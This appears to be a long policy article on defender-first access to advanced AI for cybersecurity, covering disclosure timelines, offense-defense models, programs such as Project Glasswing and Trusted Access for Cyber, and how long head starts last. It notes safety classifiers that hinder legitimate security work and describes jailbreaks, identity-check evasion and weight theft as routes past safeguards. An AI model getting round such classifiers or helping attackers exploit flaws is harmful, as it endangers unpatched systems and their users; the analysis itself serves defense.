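# Giving defenders first access to advanced AI: how head starts are run and whether they shift the offense-defense balance

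## What it means to give defenders AI first

Giving defenders AI first means letting the people who protect computer systems or public health use an advanced AI capability before most attackers can, or with fewer restrictions. The idea applies to dual-use capabilities, which are useful for both protection and harm. For example, a model that can find a weakness in a web server can help the server's owner repair it or help a thief break in. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and government agencies built several programs around this idea, most in software security and a few in biology. Most of the programs aim to give defenders a head start, a period in which they can use a capability and most attackers cannot.

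The value of a head start depends on how software flaws become known and get fixed. A flaw from late 2025 took six days to go from private report to break-in.

### One flaw, from report to attack

On November 29, 2025, a researcher named Lachlan Davidson privately reported a flaw in React, a free and very widely used toolkit for building websites. Part of React runs on the web server, where it decodes a request from a visitor's browser and calls a function. Davidson had found that a malicious request could make the server run any commands the sender chose, without a password. A software flaw that an attacker can use is called a vulnerability, and a vulnerability that the software's makers don't know about, and so haven't fixed, is called a zero-day. This one was a zero-day until Davidson reported it.

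*Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (React, 2025) includes a timeline of what happened next. Meta had received the report through its program that rewards people for reporting flaws, and its security researchers confirmed the flaw on November 30. A patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, existed by December 1. The React team then worked with hosting companies and other software projects to test the patch and set up temporary protections. On December 3 it released the patch and publicly announced the flaw, which scored 10 out of 10 on the usual severity scale.

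In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately and publishes after an agreed time, commonly 90 days. Art Manion explained the practice to the US Senate after an earlier scare, when he worked at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, which has handled such cases for three decades. In *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, Manion (2018) said that telling the public about a problem without also supplying a defense gives adversaries an advantage. He said the process ends only when users have widely installed the fix. React had a staffed team and Meta's researchers to move the process along in four days. Many other open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, rely on a maintainer, often a volunteer, who looks after the project and decides on its fixes.

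A patch protects a computer only once somebody installs it. Six other frameworks and tools relied on the faulty React code or contained it, and one of them, Next.js, needed a separate update for each of seven release lines. Website owners had to work out whether they had the code. Attackers could read the same announcement and try to develop an exploit from it, meaning a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* records scanning and exploitation attempts within hours.

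*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), a report by Japan's incident-response center, JPCERT/CC, reconstructs the attacks on one server. Somebody installed cryptocurrency-mining software on it on the afternoon of December 5, two days after the vulnerability was published. Other intruders then installed backdoors, which are hidden ways of getting back in. Suspicious requests came from more than 100 internet addresses over three days. On the evening of December 7, an intruder replaced the website with a warning, in four languages, that the owner should install the patch immediately. The break-in came to light when a user reported it. The server was compromised even though coordinated disclosure had worked about as well as it can.

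### The offense-defense balance

The React flaw also shows why it is so hard to reserve the skill of finding and testing vulnerabilities for defenders. A careful defender wants a working exploit because running it against a test machine is the surest way to check that the patch holds, but an attacker can use the same program to attack unpatched systems.

Flaws found with AI have already been used first by defenders and then by attackers. In 2026 Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori used an AI code-analysis tool to find a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. The flaw had been there since 2017, and Lee reported it to the Linux security team on March 23, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The discovery led to a repair, and Theori also published the flaw, under the name Copy Fail, with a demonstration exploit. Attackers were soon using it, and within five days hundreds more demonstration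 exploits had appeared, most of them copies, according to CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop*. The damage was limited because an attacker needs some access to a machine before using Copy Fail.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from such a discovery depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with preventing or limiting attacks, at given levels of effort on each side. The term comes from military studies, and its users have never fully agreed on what it means. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) treats it as how much each side must invest to win, relative to the other. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other meanings, including the extent of damage and the incentive to attack, and doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favors overall.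 On that view, the sensible aim is to shift the balance toward defense from wherever it now stands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a shift as making harms less likely and less severe. It also warns that tools for detecting vulnerabilities may help malicious actors find ways to break into systems.

How much each side invests matters to the definition. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that more investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, and the defender when both invest heavily. Defenders have to make that investment to benefit, so a hospital that spends nothing on security gains nothing.

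*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the fullest account of what determines whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. Publication helps attackers only if they have the skill to use the knowledge and would not have discovered it anyway, so the attackers who gain most are those who can apply an idea but not discover it. How much defenders gain depends on whether a good fix exists and how hard it is to distribute. These factors favor defenders in software, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and many programs update themselves over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a software flaw on their own, so keeping it secret gives little protection.

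Vulnerabilities in other fields can be harder to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a researcher who showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key; the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Some viruses resist vaccines altogether. The case of the Japanese server suggests that even in software, spreading a fix can be harder than the framework implies.

### Three forms of defender-first access

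The most restrictive form is early use of a model that its developer withholds from the public. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to search their own code and open-source code for flaws before similar capabilities reached less careful users, as the company expected would happen. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of serious flaws found in the first weeks. One was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

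A developer can also release a model to everyone and lift some of its blocks for users it has verified. This is what "trusted access" usually means, though the term also covers programs that give verified users a restricted model. Commercial models commonly come with safeguard classifiers, automated monitors that block or flag risky requests, and these tend to hinder legitimate security work. OpenAI has run a program called Trusted Access for Cyber since February 2026. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates the program on the React flaw that Davidson reported. Asked for a working exploit, the default GPT-5.5 refuses and may offer something harmless, such as a scanner for affected versions. If the user is a verified defender, the model writes the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to test it on, but still declines to aim the exploit at a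 live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant in limited preview under stricter verification, will also write an exploit aimed at a live website.

OpenAI says the variant is meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not significantly more capable. The defender's advantage is therefore that the model refuses fewer requests, and an attacker who gets past the safeguards or the identity check gains the same advantage.

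The distinction between withholding models and lifting blocks is already becoming less clear. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would move the Glasswing members into one tier of an expanded program for verified security professionals, with reduced blocking and access to its newest models.

Governments can also pay for defensive tools and give them away. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes UPGRADE, a program in which the US health research agency ARPA-H is investing more than $40 million to build automated tools that find and patch vulnerabilities in hospital systems. DARPA, the US defense research agency, took a broader approach with its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build such tools for open-source software. Attackers can also use a tool that is free to all, so the defenders' advantage has to come from the tool being better at repairing systems than at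 breaking into them, and from getting it to organizations that would never have bought one.

These forms share a strategy that Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon named "differential access" in 2025, which is to shape who can use an AI capability, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. *Asymmetry by Design*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's summary of that work, argues that even the most restrictive release should give defenders some access.

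### Precedents

Giving defenders AI first applies an older idea, "differential technological development", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea into a tool for funders and regulators. They draw on climate policy, where getting low-emission technologies sooner reduces the harm from technologies already in use. Their approach requires that somebody can foresee which technologies raise or lower a risk and can change their relative timing. They conclude that both are sometimes possible. Flaw-finding AI fits this scheme awkwardly because the same model is both the dangerous technology and the protective one, so a head start can only mean giving it to some people before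 others.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more optimistic version of the idea in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Buterin's "defensive acceleration" calls for building faster while choosing technologies that make defense easier than attack and do not concentrate power. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents the program as a pilot of "trusted access for defensive acceleration", although a company that decides who counts as a defender is the kind of central gatekeeper Buterin was wary of.

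OpenAI had tried a staged release once before. In February 2019 it held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University soon replicated the model and published their version to show that a malicious actor could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month, whereas OpenAI was waiting several. More fundamentally, a software company can use a month's warning to write a patch, but defenders could do little with OpenAI's delay because no patch would stop readers from believing plausible text.

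Meltdown and Spectre are closer to the programs of 2026 because defenders did have work to do before the flaws were made public. These flaws in the design of computer processors let one program read another's memory, including passwords. They were worst for cloud companies, which run different customers' programs on the same machine. The affected manufacturers learned of them in June 2017. Google's security team, which normally allows 90 days before publication, extended the deadline because the problem was complex, and SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* gives January 9, 2018 as the planned date. Fewer than ten companies knew at first, according to a letter from members of Congress quoted in Defense Daily.

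The embargo gave Microsoft, Google and Amazon time to protect their cloud customers before the details came out. The news broke on January 3, six days early, after observers noticed that operating-system developers were preparing patches for something serious. The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018) quotes Bryan Cantrill, technology chief of Joyent, a smaller cloud company that had not been warned: "Other folks had a six-month head start." Several other unwarned firms, including Scaleway, OVH and Packet, set up a shared chat channel to pass on what they could find out, as DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre* reports. The US government's own computer emergency team learned of the flaws from the news, although Lenovo and Alibaba in China had been told in advance.

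Manion nonetheless judged the process "reasonably successful", since large vendors updated many users at once. In his Senate testimony, he complained that the companies had guarded too hard against leaks. He would have told more people and kept the secret for less time, though he accepted that each additional person makes a leak more likely. Half a year also did not guarantee good fixes, as an early Meltdown update for Windows 7 mistakenly let any user read the operating system's protected memory and take complete control of the computer. Several teams had also found the flaws independently, which security researchers call rediscovery. This made secrecy fragile, because an embargo cannot bind finders nobody knows about.

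### What a head start has to achieve

These programs succeed if a head start leaves attackers with fewer ways to attack once they get the same capability. The number of flaws defenders find doesn't measure this, because a flaw is closed to attackers only if someone finds it, the maker patches it and users install the patch before attackers can find or exploit it. If the patch is released but users don't install it, the head start may even do harm for a while, because the announcement reveals a flaw that attackers can exploit on any machine without the update.

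Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gains time but cures nobody. Their cautionary example is China, which suppressed Covid-19 for two years but left many elderly people unvaccinated, and suffered a wave of deaths when the restrictions ended. They think AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than patching them, and that the organizations in greatest danger are hospitals, utilities and port authorities that may lack the staff to use a powerful model even if they get one.

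The value of a head start also depends on how many flaws there are to find. Manion told the Senate that there is "effectively an unlimited supply". If he is right, defenders could fix thousands of vulnerabilities and an attacker who needs only one would have little more trouble finding it. But if the most important programs have few enough serious flaws for defenders to find and fix them all, each repair during the head start makes the attacker's later search longer and more expensive.

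## Estimating how long a head start lasts and what it can achieve

To estimate what a head start can achieve, count one opportunity for attackers for each flaw on each machine that has it. Removing an opportunity takes finding, reporting, patching and installing, so the share removed is the product of four fractions, each counting what people have finished by the last day of the head start:

share removed = F × R × P × U

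- F is the share of attacker-findable flaws that defenders also find.
- R is the share of those flaws that defenders report to someone who can fix them.
- P is the share of reported flaws that the maker has patched.
- U is the share of affected systems whose owners have installed the patch.

The figures below are invented, to show how the arithmetic behaves.

| Illustrative case | F | R | P | U | Opportunities removed |
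|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 12.6% |
| Defenders find more flaws | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 18.9% |
| Defenders find every flaw | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 21.0% |
| Reporting, patching and updating improve | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 43.7% |

A better flaw-finding model mainly raises F. If the other three fractions stay the same, even a model that finds every flaw removes only 21% of the opportunities. Improving the three later steps removes more than twice as many, even if F doesn't change.

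The fractions vary widely between kinds of software. A browser maker that searches its own code has nobody else to report to, and its product updates itself. With the same F of 0.6, and with R at 1, P at 0.9 and U at 0.95, it would remove 51% of the opportunities. A volunteer project whose code sits inside companies' products might do far worse than the starting point.

### New code and published patches

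The product leaves out the flaws that programmers add with new code. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) notes that a company paying for bug reports may be reducing its total number of flaws, or may only be keeping up with those its updates introduce. If new code added opportunities for attackers equal to 10% of the original number during the head start, the 12.6% reduction would shrink to 2.6%.

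AI-written code is one source of new flaws. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compared code from three language models and found 17 vulnerabilities, nine of which appeared in code from all three. Recurring mistakes help attackers, who can learn one pattern and look for it in many products, but defenders can do the same.

The other omission is the patches themselves. Comparing the old and new versions of a program shows what the maker changed, and so where the flaw was. Turning that into an attack used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox security patches to its Mythos Preview model, which built working exploits from eight of them without human help. The model also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without source code to read. Each of these attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

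Less capable models can do some of this too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in its running survey *Open-weight models* that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 built working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had published in the browser's source code but had not yet shipped to users.

In the starting case, defenders find, report and patch flaws behind 18% of the opportunities. Owners install the patch in time for 12.6%, and the other 5.4% are on machines still exposed to a flaw whose location is now public. Douglas Bagnall, who helps maintain Samba, free software for sharing files between computers, addresses this risk in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). He thinks that as it gets easier to turn a patch into an exploit, it becomes more important for everyone who ships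 the same code to release the fix at the same time.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Nobody has a list of the flaws that attackers will find, so F has to be estimated from indirect evidence. The best available evidence is the rate of rediscovery. If an outside group finds 100 flaws in a program and the defenders already knew about 30 of them, the defenders have probably found about 30% of what such a group can find. Ecologists use similar reasoning to count fish, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked. The estimate for flaws will be too high if some are much easier to find than others, because both groups will find the easy ones.

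Herr and his colleagues at Harvard collected more than 2,600 vulnerability records, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that at least two different parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. In the encryption library OpenSSL, two of 57 flaws had been rediscovered. The Chrome and Firefox rates were about three points higher in the first version of the paper, from July 2017. The researchers lowered them that October after finding that some Chrome "duplicates" came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting twice.

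These rates cover only a short period for each flaw. Once a patch is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so later rediscoveries go unrecorded. For Chrome and Android, over 60% of the rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues could observe came within a month of the first report.

A second study from 2017, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, found much less overlap. Ablon and Bogart had access to more than 200 exploits that a private group had built for zero-day vulnerabilities between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders discovered and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the stockpile in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years. They suggest that people who build exploits for private use look for different flaws and use different methods than people who report flaws publicly. If so, a defender who searches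 the way bug reporters do could miss much of what a skilled attacker would use.

The security writer Hanno Böck objected that the data cannot support the one-year figure. RAND would have needed to see everyone else's secret finds to know how many flaws outsiders had discovered. The 5.76% counts only public disclosures, so it is a minimum.

AI tools seem to have raised the overlap since then, although the 2026 evidence comes mostly from maintainers' impressions. Bagnall estimates that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs are reported more than once. He was replying to Clemens Lang of Red Hat, who described independent groups using language models and reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo. In a comment reposted by Simon Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau, who receives reports on the Linux kernel's security list, said duplicates now arrived daily, "something that never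 happened before". Reports to that list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years, and most were correct. By May, Slashdot was quoting Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, on the "enormous duplication" among reports from people who used the same tools.

Herr and colleagues counted a rediscovery as real even when both parties used the same tool, because attackers can use that tool too.

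Hacking contests give firmer counts of how often researchers find bugs that are already known, though the sample is small. At Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, where researchers win money for demonstrating new exploits, four teams attacked Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The organizers at Trend Micro ruled that two of the entries were collisions, meaning they used known bugs. One of five attempts on OpenAI's Codex was a collision. According to Security Point Break (2026), a researcher whose Firefox entry the contest had turned away reported the flaw to Mozilla instead, and the fix disabled other teams' Firefox entries. A head start is meant to have the same effect, with one fix stopping several would-be attackers.

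How far this generalizes depends on the software. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten models below the frontier could find real flaws that AI had already discovered. Each model had four attempts per flaw. All ten models found 21 of the flaws, and none found 11 others. Given some context about the code, individual models found 71 to 100% of the flaws in JavaScript programs but only 16 to 62% of those in C, an older language used in operating systems and much internet infrastructure. The difference remained among flaws of the same type. On average, 8.1 of the ten models found each login or permission flaw in JavaScript, compared with 3.0 for each one in C.

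*HoF-Bench* measures the share of AI-discovered flaws that a weaker searcher can find again. F is instead the share of flaws attackers can find that defenders have found, so none of these percentages can be used directly in the formula. They suggest that defenders with a strong model would catch most of the easy flaws that a poorly equipped attacker relies on, but that the overlap is much less certain in C code.

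The illustrative F of 0.6 is higher than nearly all of the measured duplication rates. With Samba's rate of one-third and the other fractions unchanged, the share of opportunities removed falls to about 7%, and with the 2017 average of 12.7% it falls to under 3%. These estimates are probably too low for a well-funded search, since ordinary bug reporters don't go through a whole program systematically. High overlap makes defenders' repairs more useful, but it also makes an attacker more likely to find the same flaw before the patch is ready.

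### Did Mythos give defenders a lead?

These estimates assume that defenders have a capability that attackers lack. For Mythos Preview, the evidence of such an advantage is much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considers the difference large. It says earlier claims that the two models were equal arose because some testers had an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and because several of the tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished strong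 models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reached a similar view. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved on earlier ones, most clearly in simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview took over Cooling Tower, one of AISI's practice networks, in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed every time. The practice networks have no staff fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended companies.

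Counts of discovered flaws have risen sharply, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise is due to Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI looked at 21 notable organizations and found that their count of high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and a large enough search with an older model might have produced a similar jump. Anthropic points to Firefox, where Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two releases earlier. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes this progress to both better models and much better techniques for directing them and filtering the results, but does not separate their effects.

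The best test of the skeptical case is curl, a data transfer tool that is among the most heavily checked programs in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview arrived. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. The startup AISLE also says that small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That is weaker evidence than curl's result, because recognizing a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in a whole program.

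Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2017 Harvard study, rejects the idea of any lead in finding vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) calls the belief that Mythos is better at finding them "just not true" and complains that Anthropic has not released the details. A reader replied that Schneier could not know that either without the missing data.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether other models could find six flaws that public evidence linked to Mythos when given the exact file containing each one. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the open-weight model Kimi K2 found none. This counts somewhat against Schneier, since the models missed most of the flaws even with the search narrowed to one file. But six flaws is a very small sample, and the paper concludes that the public evidence cannot separate the effect of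 a model's ability from the effects of the software around it and the amount of searching.

Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Anthropic concedes that generally available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. If that is right, the head start raised F mostly by funding a bigger search. The model itself would have contributed more to R, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves people from checking false reports before they pass on the good ones.

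### How long the lead lasts

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on June 2, 2026, predicted that many rivals would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. Since the first partners had received the model in early April, that implied a head start of about 8 to 14 months. Epoch AI's benchmark trend gives a similar estimate. A developer on the trend would reach Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, seven months after April, with a 90% interval from July 2026 to May 2027.

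Open-weight models matter more to how long a head start lasts than a rival's closed models do. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run them privately and strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back. A rival's closed model does not necessarily end the head start, because its developer can monitor users and block requests.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI matched each open model to a leading closed model with a similar score and compared their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost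 seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it had fewer networks than short tasks. CAISI, the US government's testing center, judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber at its release, but significantly behind the best closed American models.

AISI calls the gap "a preparation time" for defenders. It warns against using the figure to predict how soon open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, because the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all predate that jump.

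In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark called CyberGym and trailed both on ExploitBench. The CyberGym result is weaker evidence of the model's ability than it seems, because Epoch AI had already judged that benchmark essentially saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to separate the best models. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tried the model, a much shorter head start than Anthropic's.

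In October, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, compared with an average lag of four months in general ability that it had measured earlier in the year. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives January or February, before Glasswing began. If this is the right way to count, no downloadable model had matched Mythos Preview by mid-October, and the first partners' head start had lasted at least six months. In June, Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already closed the gap. That claim seems premature given these measurements, at least for the hardest work.

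The lead was shorter for easier work. GLM-5.3 wrote exploits for Firefox flaws whose fixes had been published but not yet shipped, which shows that attackers did not need a model as good as Mythos Preview to exploit a flaw once its fix was public. Defenders may have six months before attackers can find and exploit the most difficult unknown flaws, but they may have no head start against attacks built from patches.

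Theft of a restricted model's weights could end defenders' lead over the thief at any time. The thief could run the model beyond the developer's reach, and defenders might not find out until much later. They would keep their lead over other attackers unless the thief shared the copy. Leaked access, such as through a partner's stolen account, would do less lasting damage because the developer could notice the misuse and close the account. The risk of such leaks grows with the number of partners, and in June Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations to its original 50 or so.

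A six-month head start is also short compared with the usual 90-day disclosure schedule. If a defender reports a flaw on the first day and the maker takes the full 90 days to release a patch, users have about three months to install it before the head start ends. If the defender reports the flaw in the fourth month, the 90 days end after the head start does. Later discoveries therefore increase F but may not increase the number of opportunities removed, unless makers release patches sooner.

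### When more investment helps the defender

Advanced AI will eventually let both sides search far more than they do now. A simple version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument, that such growth can favor attackers first and defenders later, starts with a program that has a fixed number of flaws. Attackers and defenders search equally hard, each side finds any given flaw with probability p, and defenders close every flaw they find. A flaw is useful to attackers if they find it and the defenders miss it, which has probability

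p × (1 − p)

With little searching, p might be 0.1, and 9% of the flaws are useful to attackers. The share is 25% when p is 0.5. It falls back to 9% when p is 0.9, because defenders have found nearly all the flaws, and to about 1% when p is 0.99. An attacker often needs only one flaw, so defenders need p to be very close to 1. In a program with 20 flaws, the attacker has an 85% chance of having at least one usable flaw when p is 0.9, and an 18% chance when p is 0.99.

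A head start lets defenders move along the curve first. If they reach 0.9 by the time attackers reach 0.5, only 5% of the flaws are useful to attackers, instead of 25%.

The argument needs the number of flaws to be limited, and it needs defenders to close what they find. The second condition is where the other three fractions come back in. Let s be the share of found flaws that defenders actually close, which is R × P × U. The formula becomes

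p × (1 − s × p)

and it turns downward only if s is greater than one half. In the illustrative starting case s is 0.21, so more searching by both sides helps attackers all the way, until 79% of the opportunities are open to them. The head start that cut the figure from 25% to 5% now cuts it only from 45% to 41%. With the three later fractions at 0.9, s is 0.73, and the attackers' share peaks at 34% before falling to 27%. Defenders do benefit from heavy investment in that case, but much less than in the version where they close everything.

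*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives reasons to doubt a further assumption, that attackers and defenders put in equal effort. CNAS points out that the strongest AI capabilities increasingly need a lot of computing power for each use. A defender has to search every system it owns and may not be able to afford that, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising target. Attackers can also tolerate an unreliable tool more easily than a company that risks breaking its own systems.

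Falling prices would help defenders do more, but they help attackers too. In AISI's tests, a long run on the simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model did not get as far.

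## Deciding whether to withhold, restrict or openly release a model

A developer whose model is months ahead of anything attackers have must decide who may use it while the lead lasts. Giving the model to only a few companies leaves most defenders unable to try it on their own systems, but releasing it to everyone without restrictions ends the head start immediately. Most decisions in 2026 fell between these extremes, and developers revised them as their safeguards improved and their rivals caught up.

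### The differential access framework

In May 2025 Shaun Ee and colleagues at IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a way to make this choice. They describe three approaches:

- Promote access: get the capability to as many defenders as possible, through open release, early-access programs or subsidies. This suits lower-risk capabilities.
- Manage access: give users more capability as they pass stricter checks. A trusted security researcher might get help writing a demonstration exploit, for instance, but not a plan for attacking a named target.
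- Deny by default: give the model only to a select few defenders, and watch continually how they use it. In the extreme case only the developer and governments may use it.

The developer chooses among them in six steps:

1. Assess what the model can do for attackers and defenders, including what others could add by training it further or building tools around it.
2. Set a specific goal, such as reducing the flaws in widely used open-source libraries.
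3. Select defenders by how securely they can use the model and how much other people depend on them.
4. Settle on one of the three approaches, or a blend.
5. Plan the policies and partnerships it needs.
6. Plan the technical controls, such as identity checks and monitoring.

The first step matters most. Ideally a developer would estimate the harm from wide access directly, using the cost of adopting the capability, the resources on each side and the damage an attack could do. IAPS considers this very difficult and suggests using the model's skill level as a stand-in. It borrows a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute that runs from 0, no security skill, to 6, the skill of a well-resourced nation-state. A model's level is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another is rated 5. Safeguards can lower the level that users can reach.

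IAPS reserves denial by default for extreme cases, such as a model that gives small criminal groups the abilities of a nation-state, or one that finds and exploits flaws so fast that coordinated disclosure no longer works.

A skill level does not show how much a release would add to what attackers already have. IAPS treats this separately and says that developers may prefer to promote a model once open-source models match it. The two considerations can conflict, since a model could score 5 when anyone can download an equally capable one. Developers should then give more weight to what attackers already have, because withholding the model would deprive only defenders.

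IAPS warns that restricting a model can also create an "offensive overhang", in which a few governments or companies hold a capability that ordinary defenders have never worked with. If one of them uses it to attack, or a thief steals it, defenders are less prepared than they would have been with some access. One of the report's proposals would reduce this risk without sharing the model. Whoever controls it would run simulated attacks on other organizations' systems and tell those organizations what failed.

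### Managing access without promoting it

By June 2026 two large programs existed. Anthropic had given its strongest model to a small group, and OpenAI was offering wider access in tiers. Ee and Kraprayoon thought that neither company had a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organizations that most needed it. They argue that promoting access takes three further kinds of work.

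The first step is to decide whom to help. One option is to start with cloud and security providers, because an improvement to their tools reaches many customers at once. Another is to start with energy, water, transport and communications, where a failure would do the most damage. Next, engineers have to turn a general model into something a water utility, for example, can run, and test it on a digital copy of the control system before using it on the real one. Finally, somebody has to install it. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest paying for engineers to work inside organizations that could not hire them on their own. They also want governments to promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, so that companies have a reason to build them.

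OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidized access over six months to Daybreak, its program for security defenders. The subsidies are meant for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits, among others. This counts as promotion under the framework, though the subsidies do not provide the staff needed to supervise the model.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026 looks like denial by default, but Ee and Kraprayoon compare it to a "rapid response force" of companies whose software everyone else relies on. Their 2025 report had listed that scheme under managed access, so the boundary between denial by default and managed access is evidently loose.

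Anthropic gave two main reasons for withholding Mythos Preview. The model could find serious flaws, and develop many of the exploits for them, with almost no human direction. The company also lacked safeguards that could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a model in its Opus line, where a failure would do less harm. Anthropic did not intend to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to release models of the same class eventually, once it had better safeguards.

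Two months later, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners. The model's ability to attack had not gone down since April, so the change was mostly in the protection around it. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards.

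The central safeguard is a set of classifiers that block plainly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic added a safety margin by also blocking requests that are probably innocent but resemble the ambiguous ones, and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin is meant to limit the harm from jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that the safeguards miss it. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only harmless answers. The worst jailbreaks are universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behavior at once.

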